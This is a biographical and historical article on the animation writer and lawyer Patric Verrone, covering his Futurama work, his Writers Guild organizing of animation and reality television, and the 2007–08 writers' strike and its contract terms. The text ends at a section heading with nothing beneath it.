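# Patric Verrone: animation writer, lawyer and Writers Guild of America West president

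## From law practice to The Critic and Futurama

Patric M. Verrone (born 1959) is an American television writer and lawyer. He wrote for the animated comedies *The Critic* and *Futurama*, and from 2005 to 2009 he served two terms as president of the Writers Guild of America West (WGA West), the Los Angeles union of film and television writers. He led the guild through a 100-day strike in 2007–08 over writers' pay for work distributed online. During the 2023 strike, he sat on the committee that bargained over generative AI, software that produces text, images or other content from patterns learned from existing work. His career is relevant to the dispute over AI because both strikes raised much the same questions about whose work the union's contract should cover and how soon a union should fight over a technology whose value nobody yet knows.

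The guild and a separate union, the Writers Guild of America East, jointly bargain with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which negotiates for the studios, networks and streaming companies ("the studios"). The unions' main contract, the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA), sets pay, rights and protections for most of the work their members do. The two unions and the AMPTP usually renegotiate it every three years, according to the Writers Guild of America East's *Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA) Overview*.

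Much of the fighting has been about residuals, the payments a writer receives for reuse of a film or programme after its first showing. The Writers Guild of America West (2022) gives the example of an episode written for a network's prime-time schedule. The writer's fee covers the script and the first broadcast. If the network reruns the episode the following summer, it owes the writer a further payment. DVD sales and digital rentals can also bring in residuals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What are residuals and how do they work?* (2023), but only credited writers receive them.

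None of this helps a writer whose work the contract doesn't cover. The union calls the kinds of work a contract covers its jurisdiction, which depends partly on which employers have signed. According to the Writers Guild of America East's *Jurisdiction*, film, television and streaming companies that employ guild writers sign the MBA or a shortened version of it. A writer working for a company that has signed neither has no claim to the MBA's minimum pay or residuals, however similar the work.

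### Law, late night and The Critic

Verrone graduated magna cum laude from Harvard College in 1981. He had been an officer of *The Harvard Lampoon*, the student humour magazine, where he got to know the future comedy writers Al Jean and Mike Reiss. He then went to Boston College Law School, where he edited the law review and graduated in 1984. According to *Scene One, Act Won*, a 2008 profile in the American Bar Association's magazine, the ABA Journal, his first legal job was working on real estate deals for a firm in Fort Myers, Florida.

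There are two accounts of why he left. He told the ABA Journal that he moved to Los Angeles because he had seen the names of his *Lampoon* friends in the credits of David Letterman's show and *Saturday Night Live*. Emerson Today's *Futurama writer shares insights at ELA*, a college news item about a talk he gave in January 2015, reports that he followed his then-girlfriend to California and her agent offered him a television job. Both accounts can be true, although the Emerson item wrongly has him practising law in Florida in 1981, three years before he had a law degree. He was a guild member by 1987, according to the Writers Guild of America West's *Past WGAW President Patric M. Verrone to Receive 2012 Morgan Cox Award* (2012), so he probably worked as a full-time lawyer for three years or less.

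He started in variety television, writing monologue jokes for *The Tonight Show Starring Johnny Carson*. Comedy writers of his generation often entered animation this way, and Conan O'Brien took a similar route, as Verrone discussed on a podcast with Sartain (2024), *Futurama Writer Producer Patric Verrone*. In 1991, he and the novelist and television writer Maiya Williams wrote an episode of the children's cartoon *Rugrats*.

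Verrone dated his real start in animation to *The Critic*, in an interview with Berman (2009), *Animated Tips on Writing with Patric Verrone*. Jean and Reiss had been running *The Simpsons* and left to create their own show about a divorced New York film critic called Jay Sherman. They offered Verrone, an old college friend, a staff job that he felt he could not refuse. The show lasted 23 episodes, on ABC in 1994 and Fox in 1995. Verrone wrote two alone, including one in which Sherman's boss runs for president and hires Sherman as his speechwriter. He wrote a third, a clip show, with nine other writers.

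He kept up his legal work alongside the comedy, and after the 2007–08 strike he told the ABA Journal, "I'll always be a lawyer." He belongs to the California and Florida bars, and he taught as an adjunct at Loyola Law School and UCLA Extension. He also edited the annual entertainment law issue of *Los Angeles Lawyer* magazine for ten years. The Writers Guild of America West's *Patric M. Verrone*, an older biography, dates the start of that job to 1996, which would put its end at about the time he became guild president. HuffPost's *Patric Verrone*, his author biography, lists service on committees of the Los Angeles County, California and American bar associations. By the time he bargained over the guild's contract, he had spent years teaching and editing in entertainment law, as well as earning his living under such contracts.

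### Credits and awards

After *The Critic*, Verrone spent two years writing for *Muppets Tonight*, which he described in 2009 as his only real break from animation. His other credits include *The Larry Sanders Show*, *Pinky and the Brain* and a 2005 *Simpsons* episode in which Homer throws a chicken pox party. He developed *Class of 3000* for Cartoon Network and wrote its pilot, which aired in 2006. Harvardwood's recent biography, *Patric M. Verrone*, also lists *Disenchantment* and *Spitting Image*.

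Verrone has spent most of his career on *Futurama*, a science-fiction comedy set about a thousand years in the future, by Matt Groening, the creator of *The Simpsons*. He has written for it since its first season in 1999, through two cancellations, four films made for DVD and two revivals. He has nineteen writing credits on the show.

| Series and run | Verrone's episodes |
|---|---|
| *The Critic*, ABC and Fox, 1994–95 | "A Pig Boy and His Dog" (1994); "All the Duke's Men" (1995); "I Can't Believe It's a Clip Show" (1995, with nine others) |
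| *Futurama*, Fox, 1999–2003 | "A Fishful of Dollars" (1999); "I Second That Emotion" (1999); "A Clone of My Own" (2000); "The Problem with Popplers" (2000, script from Darin Henry's story); "That's Lobstertainment!" (2001); "A Leela of Her Own" (2002); "The Sting" (2003) |
| *Futurama*, DVD films | *Bender's Game*, part 4 (2008, with David X. Cohen) |
| *Futurama*, Comedy Central, 2010–13 | "Attack of the Killer App" (2010); "Lrrreconcilable Ndndifferences" (2010); "Ghost in the Machines" (2011); "Decision 3012" (2012); "31st Century Fox" (2012); "Saturday Morning Fun Pit" (2013) |
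| *Futurama*, Hulu, since 2023 | "The Impossible Stream" (2023); "Beauty and the Bug" (2024); one segment of "The Futurama Mystery Liberry" (2024); "The White Hole" (2025); "Lord Nibbler in the Nothingverse" (2026) |

The most recent of these sends Nibbler, the crew's alien pet, on a one-way mission to watch a universe die, according to Bubbleblabber's review, *Futurama “Lord Nibbler in the Nothingverse”*. It belongs to the season that Hulu released from 3 August 2026. Three extra-long specials are due to follow, which the cast discussed in ABC11's *John DiMaggio, Billy West and more 'Futurama' stars dish about XXXL-sized specials* (2026). Verrone also wrote a 2014 essay on the show's military robots.

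Biographies of Verrone give different Emmy counts because his total grew over time, and each count was correct when it was written. The Television Academy, which awards the Emmys, lists eleven nominations and three wins, in 1998 for *Muppets Tonight* and in 2002 and 2011 for *Futurama*. An older biography from the Writers Guild of America West gives eight nominations and two wins, which matches the Academy's list between 2004 and 2011. In January 2012 the guild counted nine nominations and three wins. HuffPost later gave ten nominations, and Harvardwood eleven. The number of Annie Awards he has won, the animation industry's own prizes, is less clear. The guild counted three in 2012, while Harvardwood and New America, a Washington think tank where he was a fellow, count two.

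Verrone's first Emmy nomination, in 1989, was for writing on *The Tonight Show*. The others went to whole programmes, and he shared them with colleagues. The *Futurama* nominations usually list him as "supervising producer" or "co-executive producer", but according to Sartain, a producer credit on an animated show is usually just a title for an established writer. The guild has honoured his writing more directly, giving him its lifetime award for animation writing in 2002 and nominating him for "The Sting" in 2004 and "Lrrreconcilable Ndndifferences" in 2011.

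### How a Futurama script was made

In April 2009, Verrone explained to Berman the steps in making a typical episode. He said the system came from *The Simpsons* and had spread to the rest of prime-time animation.

A Futurama episode began with a premise, which David X. Cohen, who ran the show, had to approve. The assigned writer then supervised the "breaking" of the story, which meant working out three acts on index cards pinned to a cork board. Once Cohen had approved the story, part of the staff spent a few days pitching jokes for each scene. The writer took a week to turn this material into a detailed beat-by-beat outline, often with long passages of dialogue. Cohen gave notes on the outline, and the staff pitched more jokes if there was time. The writer then had two weeks to finish a first draft of the script.

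The draft then went to "the table", where the staff spent a day or two rewriting each act and another day polishing the whole. The cast read the result aloud in front of the animation directors and executives, and the writers had about a day to revise it before the actors recorded their lines. The animators drew storyboards from the script and the edited sound, and Cohen and the episode's writer annotated them and sometimes rewrote them a little. The animators then turned the storyboards into an animatic, a rough video of the full episode. The writing staff watched it and spent a day going through the script line by line.

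After the actors recorded the new lines, the episode went to Korea for colour animation. When it came back several months later, the staff watched it and spent another day rewriting it one last time. They changed less in this rewrite because changes were expensive by then. From premise to finished episode took about ten months.

By these figures, the assigned writer had roughly three weeks to write the outline and the draft. The staff then rewrote the script at four points, for about seven to ten working days in all. This is one producer's description of how an episode was supposed to go, and some no doubt went differently. Still, it strongly suggests that a script was a group effort. Cohen had a say at nearly every stage, colleagues supplied jokes before the writer had written a page, and the last changes to the dialogue came months after the actors first recorded it.

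The on-screen credit shows very little of this. Verrone is the credited writer of "The Sting", and because only credited writers receive residuals, a colleague whose jokes survived every rewrite earns nothing extra when a channel reruns the episode. The staff can even this out by taking turns, and in the 2025 season ten different writers each had sole credit for one of the ten episodes. Still, much of a comedy writer's work goes into scripts credited to someone else, and for that work the writer earns only the regular pay for the job.

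Verrone told Berman that the process was the same as on a live-action sitcom. Sartain's podcast notes make the same comparison, but only for prime-time shows, because writers' rooms work differently on cartoons with smaller budgets. But writers on live-action network sitcoms worked under the MBA, while writers on *The Simpsons* had no guild contract until an organizing drive that Verrone joined in 1998.

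## Which writers the union should cover: animation and reality television

Much animation writing lay outside the guild's contract because of how studios made cartoons before television. Early cartoons rarely had scripts. Artists worked out the story in storyboard drawings, with "gag men" supplying jokes, so the animation artists' union also admitted the people who wrote the stories. According to Miller's *Better For All Concerned* (1998), full scripts became normal only in the 1970s, when half-hour television cartoons took over. By then cartoon writers belonged to Local 839 of the International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees (IATSE), a large union of entertainment crews and craftspeople. The local is now called the Animation Guild.

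Miller chaired the WGA West's caucus for animation writers, and he thought Local 839 was the wrong union for them. Writers made up less than a tenth of its members, and the local grouped them with storyboard artists as "Story Persons". Most of the artists earned a weekly wage, while most writers were freelancers who sold one script at a time. Miller doubted that the artists would ever hold out in negotiations for something that helped only writers.

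The guild asked the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that decides which workers bargain together, to separate animation writers from Local 839. The board refused, partly because writers and animators had shared a bargaining unit for so long, according to the Writers Guild of America West's *Getting Your Animation Project Covered*. The guild dates the attempt to the early 1970s. Steve Hulett of the Animation Guild, in the comments on *Correcting Deadline Hollywood's Misrepresentations* (2008), put it in the 1980s, so there may have been two attempts.

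The guild normally forbids its members to write for companies that haven't signed its contract, but federal law prevents it from enforcing the rule where another union represents the writers. An employer can still agree to a guild deal, so coverage in animation depends on whether the writers can persuade or pressure a company to accept one.

Writers without that leverage earned much less than guild rates. In 1988, studios typically paid $3,000 to $6,000 for a half-hour cartoon script, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cartoon Writers Union Targets Firm in Burbank*. The guild minimum for a half-hour network show was $12,176, plus residuals. Local 839's minimum fee was far below the going rate, and its contract let a studio count anything above the minimum as payment for extra drafts, at $750 each. A writer who got $2,000 over the minimum owed the studio at least two more drafts before it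 had to pay again, as Miller explained. The pay gap lasted. Kim (2023), in *Storyboards and Solidarity*, put a writer's weekly pay at about $2,500 in the Animation Guild and $5,000 plus residuals in the Writers Guild.

When Berman asked Verrone in 2009 what advice he had for people who wanted to break into animation, he answered, "Learn auto mechanics." He said that a guild contract was very hard to get outside network prime time, and that people without one could expect low pay, few benefits, little creative control or recognition, and no residuals or share of the profits.

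### The Fox agreement

By the late 1990s, the writers of Fox's prime-time cartoons could see how much more their live-action colleagues earned, and together they demanded Writers Guild coverage. The guild and Fox signed a deal in August 1998 that covered *The Simpsons*, *King of the Hill*, *Futurama* and *Family Guy*. Miller reported the deal the following month, so his date is more reliable than the 1997 date the Animation Guild gave a decade later. The Writers Guild sometimes adds a fifth show, *The PJs*, but Miller listed it separately. The Writers Guild already had an animation contract for Miller's own children's series, *Pocket Dragon Adventures*.

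Kim describes the terms as higher pay and guild membership, which put the writers on a par with live-action writers. The ABA Journal also mentions health insurance from News Corp., Fox's parent company. Residuals may have been worth the most in the long run, because these shows have been rerun around the world for decades. Disney, which later bought the Fox studio, paid $5.25 million in interest alone on late residuals for *Futurama* and four other Fox cartoons, according to the Writers Guild of America West's *Guild Wins Late Pay Interest From Disney*. More than 250 writers shared the money, an average of about $20,000 each.

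The ABA Journal credits Verrone with organizing his fellow Fox writers. He was then a writer and producer on *Futurama*, which had yet to air, and sat on the animation caucus's steering committee. But the guild's account, *Animation Writers Have Been Paying the Price for Studio Greed* (2022), describes him as one of a group of leaders that included Mike Scully of *The Simpsons*. That is probably more accurate, since the demand worked because the writers on all the shows made it at once.

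The deal started his career in the guild. Members elected him to the board in 1999 and made him secretary-treasurer in 2001, and he set up and chaired the guild's Organizing Committee. The animation caucus gave him its lifetime achievement award in October 2002 for this work as much as for his scripts. Miller praised his writing for *Futurama* and said he had kept animation writers' needs "at the forefront" as a board member, officer and contract negotiator, according to the Writers Guild of America West's *Animation Writers Honor Patric Verrone With Lifetime Achievement Award* (2002).

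The Fox agreement did not benefit the artists. David A. Goodman, a *Family Guy* writer who later became Writers Guild president, told Kim that the storyboard artists and character designers on these shows stayed under the Animation Guild. Kim argues that their work mattered as much to the story as the writers' work, yet they earned a fraction of what the writers did.

Some people in animation think that writers who leave the Animation Guild make things worse for the artists. The writer AC Bradley warned in 2020 that if a showrunner refuses Animation Guild coverage, the studio can make all the artists' jobs non-union, according to Cartoon Brew's *WGA Inflames Tensions*. The Writers Guild answers that a studio can sign with both unions, one for the writing and the other for everything else. This is true, but the artists would still lose the allies who could help them most in a strike. Even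 Mark Evanier, a member of both unions who wanted the writers to move, wrote in *Toontown Labor News* that getting the writers to walk out is the first step in halting production.

In 2008, the writers of Sony's prime-time cartoon *Sit Down, Shut Up* stopped work to demand Writers Guild coverage, but the Animation Guild (IATSE Local 839) had had a contract with Sony's television animation division since April 1997. Hulett pointed out that federal law didn't allow the Writers Guild to organize writers who already had a union. Sony settled by giving each writer a six-figure deal for a future pilot under the Writers Guild's contract, and standard Writers Guild terms for their work on the series, as Verrone (2009) told members in *A Letter from WGA President Patric Verrone*. The writers got most of what they wanted, but the Writers Guild gained no jurisdiction because the show itself stayed under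 the IATSE contract.

### The 2005 election

Verrone ran for president in 2005, pledging to spend up to 30 percent of the guild's budget on organizing writers in reality television, animation, cable and independent film. He won 68 percent of the vote, beating the screenwriter Ted Elliott by 1,301 to 591, according to Goldberg in *Major Upset at the WGA*. Fewer than 1,900 of the guild's about 9,500 writers voted for president.

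Verrone's allies also won control of the board, and less than a week after the election it fired the executive director, John McLean, by 14 votes to 1. McLean had been a labour relations executive at CBS and had led the contract talks in 2001 and 2004. Verrone's side thought McLean recruited too slowly and that the guild was too weak to win higher DVD residuals. The board replaced him with David Young, the guild's head of organizing, first temporarily, then permanently in 2006. Verrone said he wanted the guild to have "an organizer at its helm", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Writers Guild Fires Top Exec*.

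Young had already been running the guild's reality television campaign, which Verrone did not start. Verrone's predecessor, Daniel Petrie Jr., announced it in June 2005 and called reality television a "sweatshop", according to *Organizing reality* by the screenwriter John August (2005). Petrie then backed Elliott for president. The two camps seem to have agreed that reality writers needed a union, and to have differed more over how much the guild should spend to organize them.

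### The Top Model strike

The campaign's biggest fight was over *America's Next Top Model*, a modelling contest that the new CW network was using to launch its first season. Twelve people with various producer titles shaped the show's stories by going through the footage, deciding which contestants to follow and writing outlines. The editors then cut each episode to fit the outlines. In July 2006 the twelve asked for a guild contract, with union-rate pay and health benefits. The Screen Actors Guild (2006) dates the formal demand to 12 July and the deadline for a reply to 19 July. The company let the deadline pass, and the twelve walked out on 21 July.

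Ken Mok, the executive producer, said he would negotiate if the staff chose the guild in an election run by the labor board. Verrone called this a "delay tactic", but the guild asked for an election on 16 August. Five days later Mok filed a charge with the board, and this stopped the election, according to TVWeek's *New Twist in ‘Model’ Strife* (2006). Mok alleged that IATSE, which had organized the show's editors the year before, also claimed the story work and had threatened economic action.

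The guild's lawyer said that IATSE had no interest in representing the story staff. But at a labor board hearing, Below the Line reported, IATSE argued that its existing contract ruled out a vote. The board's local office sent the dispute to Washington, where it could take years. Mok may have had a real problem with two unions, but his offer of an election is hard to trust because his own charge prevented one.

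Meanwhile, the editors finished the episodes. The pickets stopped on 29 September, when production went on break and the guild stopped strike pay, according to TVWeek's *‘Model’ Picket Protest Kaput* (2006). In November the guild accused the company of illegally eliminating the strikers' jobs. Mok said the show now gave its footage straight to the editors and that this was more efficient. Verrone called it "illegal strikebreaking" in Next TV's *Top Model Takes Strikers Off Payroll*. By January 2007 all twelve had lost their jobs, and the guild was still waiting for the labor board to decide which union should represent them.

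Producers generally held that people in these jobs were editors, not writers. The strikers disagreed, and one of them, Clint Catalyst, told Time that shaping a story line for each contestant was "just what a writer on Lost would do." The editors' success in taking over is good evidence that the two jobs overlapped, but it doesn't show that nobody was writing, because somebody still had to decide what the story was. Editors now did that under an IATSE contract, much as storyboard artists had once written cartoons under a Local 839 contract.

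### Was it worth the effort?

Verrone's main argument was that a strike had less force in an industry where the guild didn't have "greater control of the work force", as he told TVWeek in January 2007 for its profile *12 to Watch* (2007). He made the point again after the 2007–08 strike, telling the ABA Journal that it had taken sitcoms and dramas off the air but not reality shows. The 2023 strike provided more evidence for his argument, this time from animation. Writers Guild members on shows covered by the Animation Guild had to keep working, and one animation writer told Kim that studios were offering strikers jobs on cartoons outside the Writers Guild's contract.

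He also told Berman that newcomers who take the low-paid jobs established animation writers turn down are "driving down everyone else's wages". This is plausible, since a studio that can get a cartoon written for half the price has less reason to offer a guild contract. But the pay figures show only that uncovered writers earn less, not how much covered writers lose as a result.

Some members objected, with some reason, when Verrone tried to bring reality writers into the guild's main contract. A union can only hold out for so many demands at once, and a demand made for outsiders may mean giving up one for members, such as better DVD residuals. The guild dropped its reality and animation proposals during the 2007–08 talks. It also had plenty to do for its existing members. When Verrone ran for president again in 2011, August praised his work organizing the guild internally but thought the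 guild could do much better at enforcing the contract it already had.

*Top Model* also exposes a weakness in the argument about strikes, because the show carried on after its story staff walked out. Its ratings among viewers aged 18 to 34 were 10 percent higher that autumn than a year earlier, though it had also moved to a new network. A guild contract would have given these workers better pay and benefits, but it wouldn't have made them harder to replace. To stop reality television in a strike, the guild would probably also have needed the editors, who belonged to IATSE.

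By May 2009, the organizing drive had made considerable gains outside reality television. Verrone's letter to members listed fifteen Comedy Central programmes that the guild had organized one at a time, with a short work stoppage along the way, and 26 companies that had signed its contract to make shows for the internet. For reality television, it listed strikes, publicity and lawsuits, but no contracts. Two of the lawsuits, which writers had brought against production companies, were settling for $4.5 million. The guild did best where employers wanted particular writers and no other union was an obstacle, as at Fox in 1998.

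Guild contracts still cover only some animation. In 2022 Verrone, Scully and Goodman led a campaign urging guild members to insist on guild contracts for animation, and more than 1,900 signed a pledge. "We won't write it if it isn't covered," Verrone said. That year, Raphael Bob-Waksberg, the creator of *BoJack Horseman*, threatened to leave a new cartoon unless it got a guild contract. The network refused, and he left. The *WGAW Adult Animation Report Card* now grades studios on how willing they are to cover adult animation. It reports that 20th Television, which now belongs to Disney, still makes guild deals. Fox Entertainment, a separate company, has refused to and gets an F.

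## The 2007–08 strike over the internet and the dispute about its results

The MBA came up for renewal in 2007, two years into Verrone's presidency. The main dispute was over "new media", the industry's term at the time for the internet and mobile devices. Apple was already selling episodes of *Lost* for $1.99 each, and writers had no agreement with the studios on a share of that money. The guild had also heard that studios were asking established writers to write short episodes for mobile phones for free, according to the Writers Guild of America's *How the Web Was Won* (2023).

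### The home-video precedent

Verrone based his case on the history of home video. According to Below the Line, he said at the press conference announcing the strike that writers had accepted low residuals on VHS and DVD to help launch those formats. The studios now wanted to use the DVD formula for downloads, even though a download has no disc or case to manufacture.

The home video formula dated from 1985, when a film on tape cost $40 to $100 and the studios called home video an unproven market. Writers got 0.3 percent of the first million dollars of reported gross and 0.36 percent after that. Tapes then became much cheaper to make and DVDs replaced them, but the rate stayed the same. At 0.3 percent, writers got four and a half cents on a disc that brought the studio $15. By early 2004, the studios were earning more than twice as much from home video as from cinemas. "Forget fool me twice,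 this was fool me the fourth time," Verrone said later.

The studios answered that it was too early to know which online format would succeed, according to a Boston College (2007) news item about its former law student. In *100 Days That Changed Hollywood*, an oral history by Ford and Rose (2018), Barry Meyer, who chaired Warner Bros. during the strike, recalled the studios' position as "Let's see what develops in three years". Meyer still thought this was logical but admitted that the studios had a credibility problem because they had made the same argument about home video.

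The studios were right about the uncertainty, as Verrone later conceded. He told Written By's *Today in Guild History* that the guild couldn't foresee whether subscriptions, advertising or single purchases would become the main source of revenue, but expected the industry to find a way to make a lot of money. Uncertainty is a better argument against a fixed fee than against a percentage, however, because a studio that earns nothing online owes nothing under a percentage. The studios still worried that a rate agreed while the business was tiny might prove expensive once it grew, and would be hard to lower. Early formulas can last a long time, as the DVD rate had, though that one favoured the studios.

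The studios first proposed putting off all internet pay until after a study, basing residuals on profits, and making 39 pages of cuts to existing terms, including pensions and health benefits, according to United Hollywood's *Letter From The Presidents With Deal Summary* (2008), which reprints a letter from Verrone and his East Coast counterpart, Michael Winship. Some of these proposals were probably bargaining chips, but they gave writers reason to doubt that the studios only wanted more time.

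### From re-election to the return to work

The talks began in July and soon stalled. In September, the day before the talks resumed, members re-elected Verrone with 90.2 percent of 1,286 ballots, according to the San Fernando Valley Business Journal. That is about 1,160 votes, fewer than he won in 2005, so his large margin partly reflected a weak challenge. The October vote to authorize a strike, which passed with 90.3 percent, was better evidence that members supported his approach.

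David Young, the guild's executive director, was its chief negotiator, although the ABA Journal gave Verrone that title. The studios regarded Young as their main opponent and complained that he didn't understand entertainment. Verrone joked that he'd had to explain to Young the difference between *The Sopranos* and *The Simpsons*. John Bowman, a television writer, chaired the negotiating committee. Verrone, as elected president, led the board and made the guild's case to members and the public.

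On 4 November the guild provisionally dropped its demand to double the DVD rate, but the talks failed. About 12,000 writers in the two unions walked out the next day. Late-night shows stopped almost at once. Scripted series could have kept filming finished scripts for a while, but many showrunners, the writers in charge of a series, also refused to do their producing work. On *The Office*, the actor Steve Carell stayed away from an episode that was ready to film, and production stopped.

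Talks broke down again on 7 December, with the two sides still far apart on new media. The studios blamed guild demands unrelated to the internet. They also hired political publicists, including two who had worked for Bill Clinton during the Monica Lewinsky scandal. Verrone told the ABA Journal that members panicked at the news, but the guild had plenty of unemployed writers who could make YouTube videos in reply.

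The guild then tried signing companies one at a time. A deal with David Letterman's production company on 28 December let two CBS late-night shows return with their writers. This annoyed the other hosts, who had to come back without theirs. Jon Stewart had arranged for *The Daily Show* to offer the same terms, but the guild refused. According to Ford and Rose's history, Jimmy Kimmel, who had spent most of his savings supporting his staff, still called the Letterman deal a bad idea.

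By January the strike was hurting both sides. The Golden Globes became a press conference after actors refused to cross the picket line. On 14 January the studios cancelled more than 40 long-term deals with writer-producers. About three dozen writers met at the home of Jonathan Prince, who ran the drama *Cane*, and some wanted the guild to promise in advance to accept whatever terms the directors got. Two guild representatives persuaded them to wait. The Los Angeles Times (2023) contrasted these divisions with the greater solidarity of the 2023 strike.

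The Directors Guild reached its own agreement on 17 January, without striking. It won jurisdiction over internet programmes and roughly doubled the rate for download sales, according to the Directors Guild of America's *DGA and AMPTP Reach Tentative Agreement on Terms of New Contract* (2008). Its outside lawyer, Ken Ziffren, said a union gets better terms by settling well before a deadline. John Wells, a former president of the writers' guild, thought the agreement had greatly weakened the writers' position.

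Informal talks between the writers and the studios followed, and Verrone announced that the guild had withdrawn its reality and animation proposals. The studios had asked for an entertainment lawyer on the writers' side, so the guild brought in Alan Wertheimer and asked the studios to send chief executives in return. Bob Iger of Disney and Peter Chernin of News Corp. joined the talks. Verrone thought Iger was eager to save the Academy Awards, which were weeks away. Bowman recalled that some board members might still have held out for animation or DVDs, and that he feared a public split.

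Verrone and Winship sent members the terms on 9 February, arguing that further gains were unlikely to justify the risk of staying on strike. Three days later, more than 92 percent voted to return to work. Members ratified the contract on 26 February with 93.6 percent of 4,060 votes in favour, according to the Writers Guild of America East's *Writers Guild Members Overwhelmingly Ratify New Contract* (2008).

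### What the settlement said

The table compares the studios' last offer before the strike with the final terms. It draws on the guild's own comparison and on its 2008 summary, which Next TV's *Tentative WGA Pact Sets New-Media Residuals* reprints. "Distributor's gross" is roughly what a distributor receives for a programme before deducting its costs. The studios had offered a share of "producer's gross", which by the guild's figures was a fifth as large.

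| Term | Studios' offer, 4 November 2007 | Final deal, February 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Work written for the internet | Only drama based on scripted programmes already under the contract | All work by professional writers, and other work above a budget threshold |
| Television streamed with advertising, first year | Free for 6 weeks, then 0.24% of distributor's gross | Free for 17 or 24 days, then a fixed fee; a 2% formula for network prime time in the contract's third year |
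| Television streamed with advertising, later years | 0.24% of distributor's gross | 2% of distributor's gross |
| Download sales | 0.3% and 0.36% of distributor's gross | 0.36%, rising to 0.7% for television after 100,000 sales and 0.65% for films after 50,000 |
| Access to records of internet deals | None | Quarterly inspection, without redactions |

The jurisdiction clause was broad. One film or television credit, or one published novel, made someone a "professional writer". The contract also covered anything based on a programme already under it, whoever wrote it. Original work by newcomers qualified if it cost more than $15,000 a minute, $300,000 a programme or $500,000 a series. The Writers Guild of America East's *Sideletter on Literary Material Written for Programs Made for New Media* (2011) limits "new media" to platforms known on 13 February 2008 and explicitly includes the internet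 and mobile phones.

For a ten-minute web spin-off of a network drama, the contract guaranteed the writer $618 for the first two minutes and $309 for each of the other eight, or $3,090 in total. The contract also covered original internet series, giving their writers pension and health contributions and guild control of credits, but it set no minimum fee, so writers had to negotiate their own.

The streaming formula was less generous than "2 percent" sounds. In the contract's third year, it paid 2 percent of an assumed $40,000 for each 26-week period that an episode of an hour-long network drama was streamed with advertising after the free period. The writer therefore received $800 per period, or $1,600 for a full year. The rate the studios had offered in November would have produced $96 per period on the same $40,000.

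But the $40,000 was a fixed assumption. If the episode brought in $200,000 over 26 weeks, the writer still got $800, or 0.4 percent. The writer got 2 percent of the actual receipts only after that first year, which would be $4,000 on the same $200,000. One reader of the United Hollywood blog called it "a hard cap of $1600 for a year of use." Another pointed to a *Variety* report that most streaming views came within three to five days, when the studio owed nothing.

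The higher download rates applied only to titles that sold well. Even if a studio had kept the full $1.99 for an episode, the writer would have received at most $716 from the first 100,000 sales. The guild's 2023 account lists only the higher rates, which makes the gain look larger than it was for most programmes.

Access to records may have been more valuable than these sums, because the guild couldn't verify percentage-based payments without checking the receipts. It could now see the studios' internet deals and viewing data. The contract also included a test of whether the price was reasonable when a studio sold a programme to a related company, since a low price would have reduced the residual.

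### What the strike bought and what it cost

It is hard to say how much of this the strike won, because the directors got similar terms without striking. Digital Media Law (2008), a legal blog, described the writers' new media residuals as "pretty much the same" as the directors', with a few exceptions such as the 2 percent formula in the third year. Some members also saw an improvement in the writers' deal covering professionals regardless of budget. These gains were useful but modest for 26 more days on strike.

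The writers' strike, however, probably helped the directors get their terms. On 4 November the studios were refusing to cover most original internet work, but ten weeks into the strike they conceded that coverage to the directors. They may have planned all along to save the concession for the directors, but the strike gave them a strong reason to settle with one of the guilds.

Estimates of the damage vary widely:

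- Jerry Nickelsburg of UCLA's Anderson School of Management predicted a loss of $380 million in Los Angeles. Stanhope (2007), in *Writers’ strike impact analyzed*, reported that he used employment and income data and comparisons with the 1988 strike. He allowed for the scripts and episodes that studios had stockpiled, and for reality shows, which made up 46 percent of local television production.
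- Jack Kyser of the Los Angeles County Economic Development Corporation put the loss at $2.5 billion. His figure included wages from cancelled shows and delayed films, as well as lost business for suppliers such as florists and limousine drivers, according to TV Technology's *Writer’s strike cost $2.5 billion*.
- The Milken Institute's *Writers' strike leaves California with a $2.1 billion loss* covered the whole state and projected the effects to the end of 2008, including 37,700 lost jobs. It counted the wider effects of entertainment workers spending less.

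The Milken Institute also claimed that the strike had tipped California into recession. Kyser disputed this, although he thought its total was about right. McNary (2008) reports in *WGA strike costs California $2.1 Billion* that Nickelsburg rejected the total as well. He said the loss was below even his own estimate of $380 million, which had assumed a five-month strike, and pointed out that personal income and employment in the Los Angeles region hadn't fallen in the last quarter of 2007. The income and employment figures are a serious objection to the largest estimates, but they cover only the first eight weeks of the strike and reveal little about who lost the money.

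Crew members had the strongest complaint, because they lost work for a contract that gave them no residuals. Prince mentioned a caterer who lost her home loan and a set worker who had to leave Los Angeles. A camera assistant wrote on United Hollywood that colleagues were living on their savings and retirement funds. Verrone acknowledged the hardship to the ABA Journal. He had argued before the strike that a good settlement would benefit the whole industry, but for many crew members any benefit came too late to make up for the lost wages.

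Some writers never recovered either. Elena Tropp, a screenwriter who had picketed with her baby, found it much harder to get work and soon left the business. NBC filled its schedule with more reality television, including a celebrity version of *The Apprentice* with Donald Trump.

A United Hollywood reader recalled that the guild's original demands would have cost the studios $151 million over three years, and that the studios' first offer would have cost them $32 million. If those figures are right, even if the guild had won all its demands, writers would have gained less in those three years than Nickelsburg's estimate of the damage. The strike was worth it financially only if the new terms led to much larger payments under later contracts.

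### The elections of 2009 and 2011

A term limit kept Verrone from running for president again in 2009. He endorsed Elias Davis, the guild's secretary-treasurer, who lost narrowly to John Wells. The Los Angeles Times' *John Wells wins Writers Guild president’s post, again* (2009) reports that Wells had supported the strike but criticized the leadership for alienating the directors, failing to organize reality television and being too confrontational. During the campaign, Verrone and Bowman accused Wells of undermining the 2008 talks through secret contact with the Directors Guild. Wells called the accusation "false and ludicrous", and he and Bowman later put it down to a misunderstanding.

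John Wells won the presidency with 52.8 percent of the vote and told TheWrap, in *John Wells Elected WGA President*, that the strike had been "necessary". Members also elected Verrone to the board and his ally Tom Schulman as vice president, so the result was not a clear rejection of Verrone.

Verrone did worse when he ran himself in 2011. Chris Keyser, a co-creator of *Party of Five*, beat him with 1,221 votes, or 60 percent. Keyser's supporters called Verrone a polarizing figure who had damaged relations with other unions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Writers Guild of America, West elects Chris Keyser as president*. Shawn Ryan, who had served on the 2007 negotiating committee and backed Davis in 2009, now supported Keyser. But in 2018 Ryan said that failing to win jurisdiction over the internet would have been a disaster.

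In 2023, after co-chairing the negotiating committee in that year's strike, Keyser told August that Verrone, Bowman and Young had restored the guild as a fighting force after nearly two decades in which it feared its own power. He thought the 2007–08 strike had achieved its main goal "at some cost" and had exposed divisions among writers. His favourable view carries some weight because he had campaigned against Verrone's style of leadership.

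### What the growth of streaming showed

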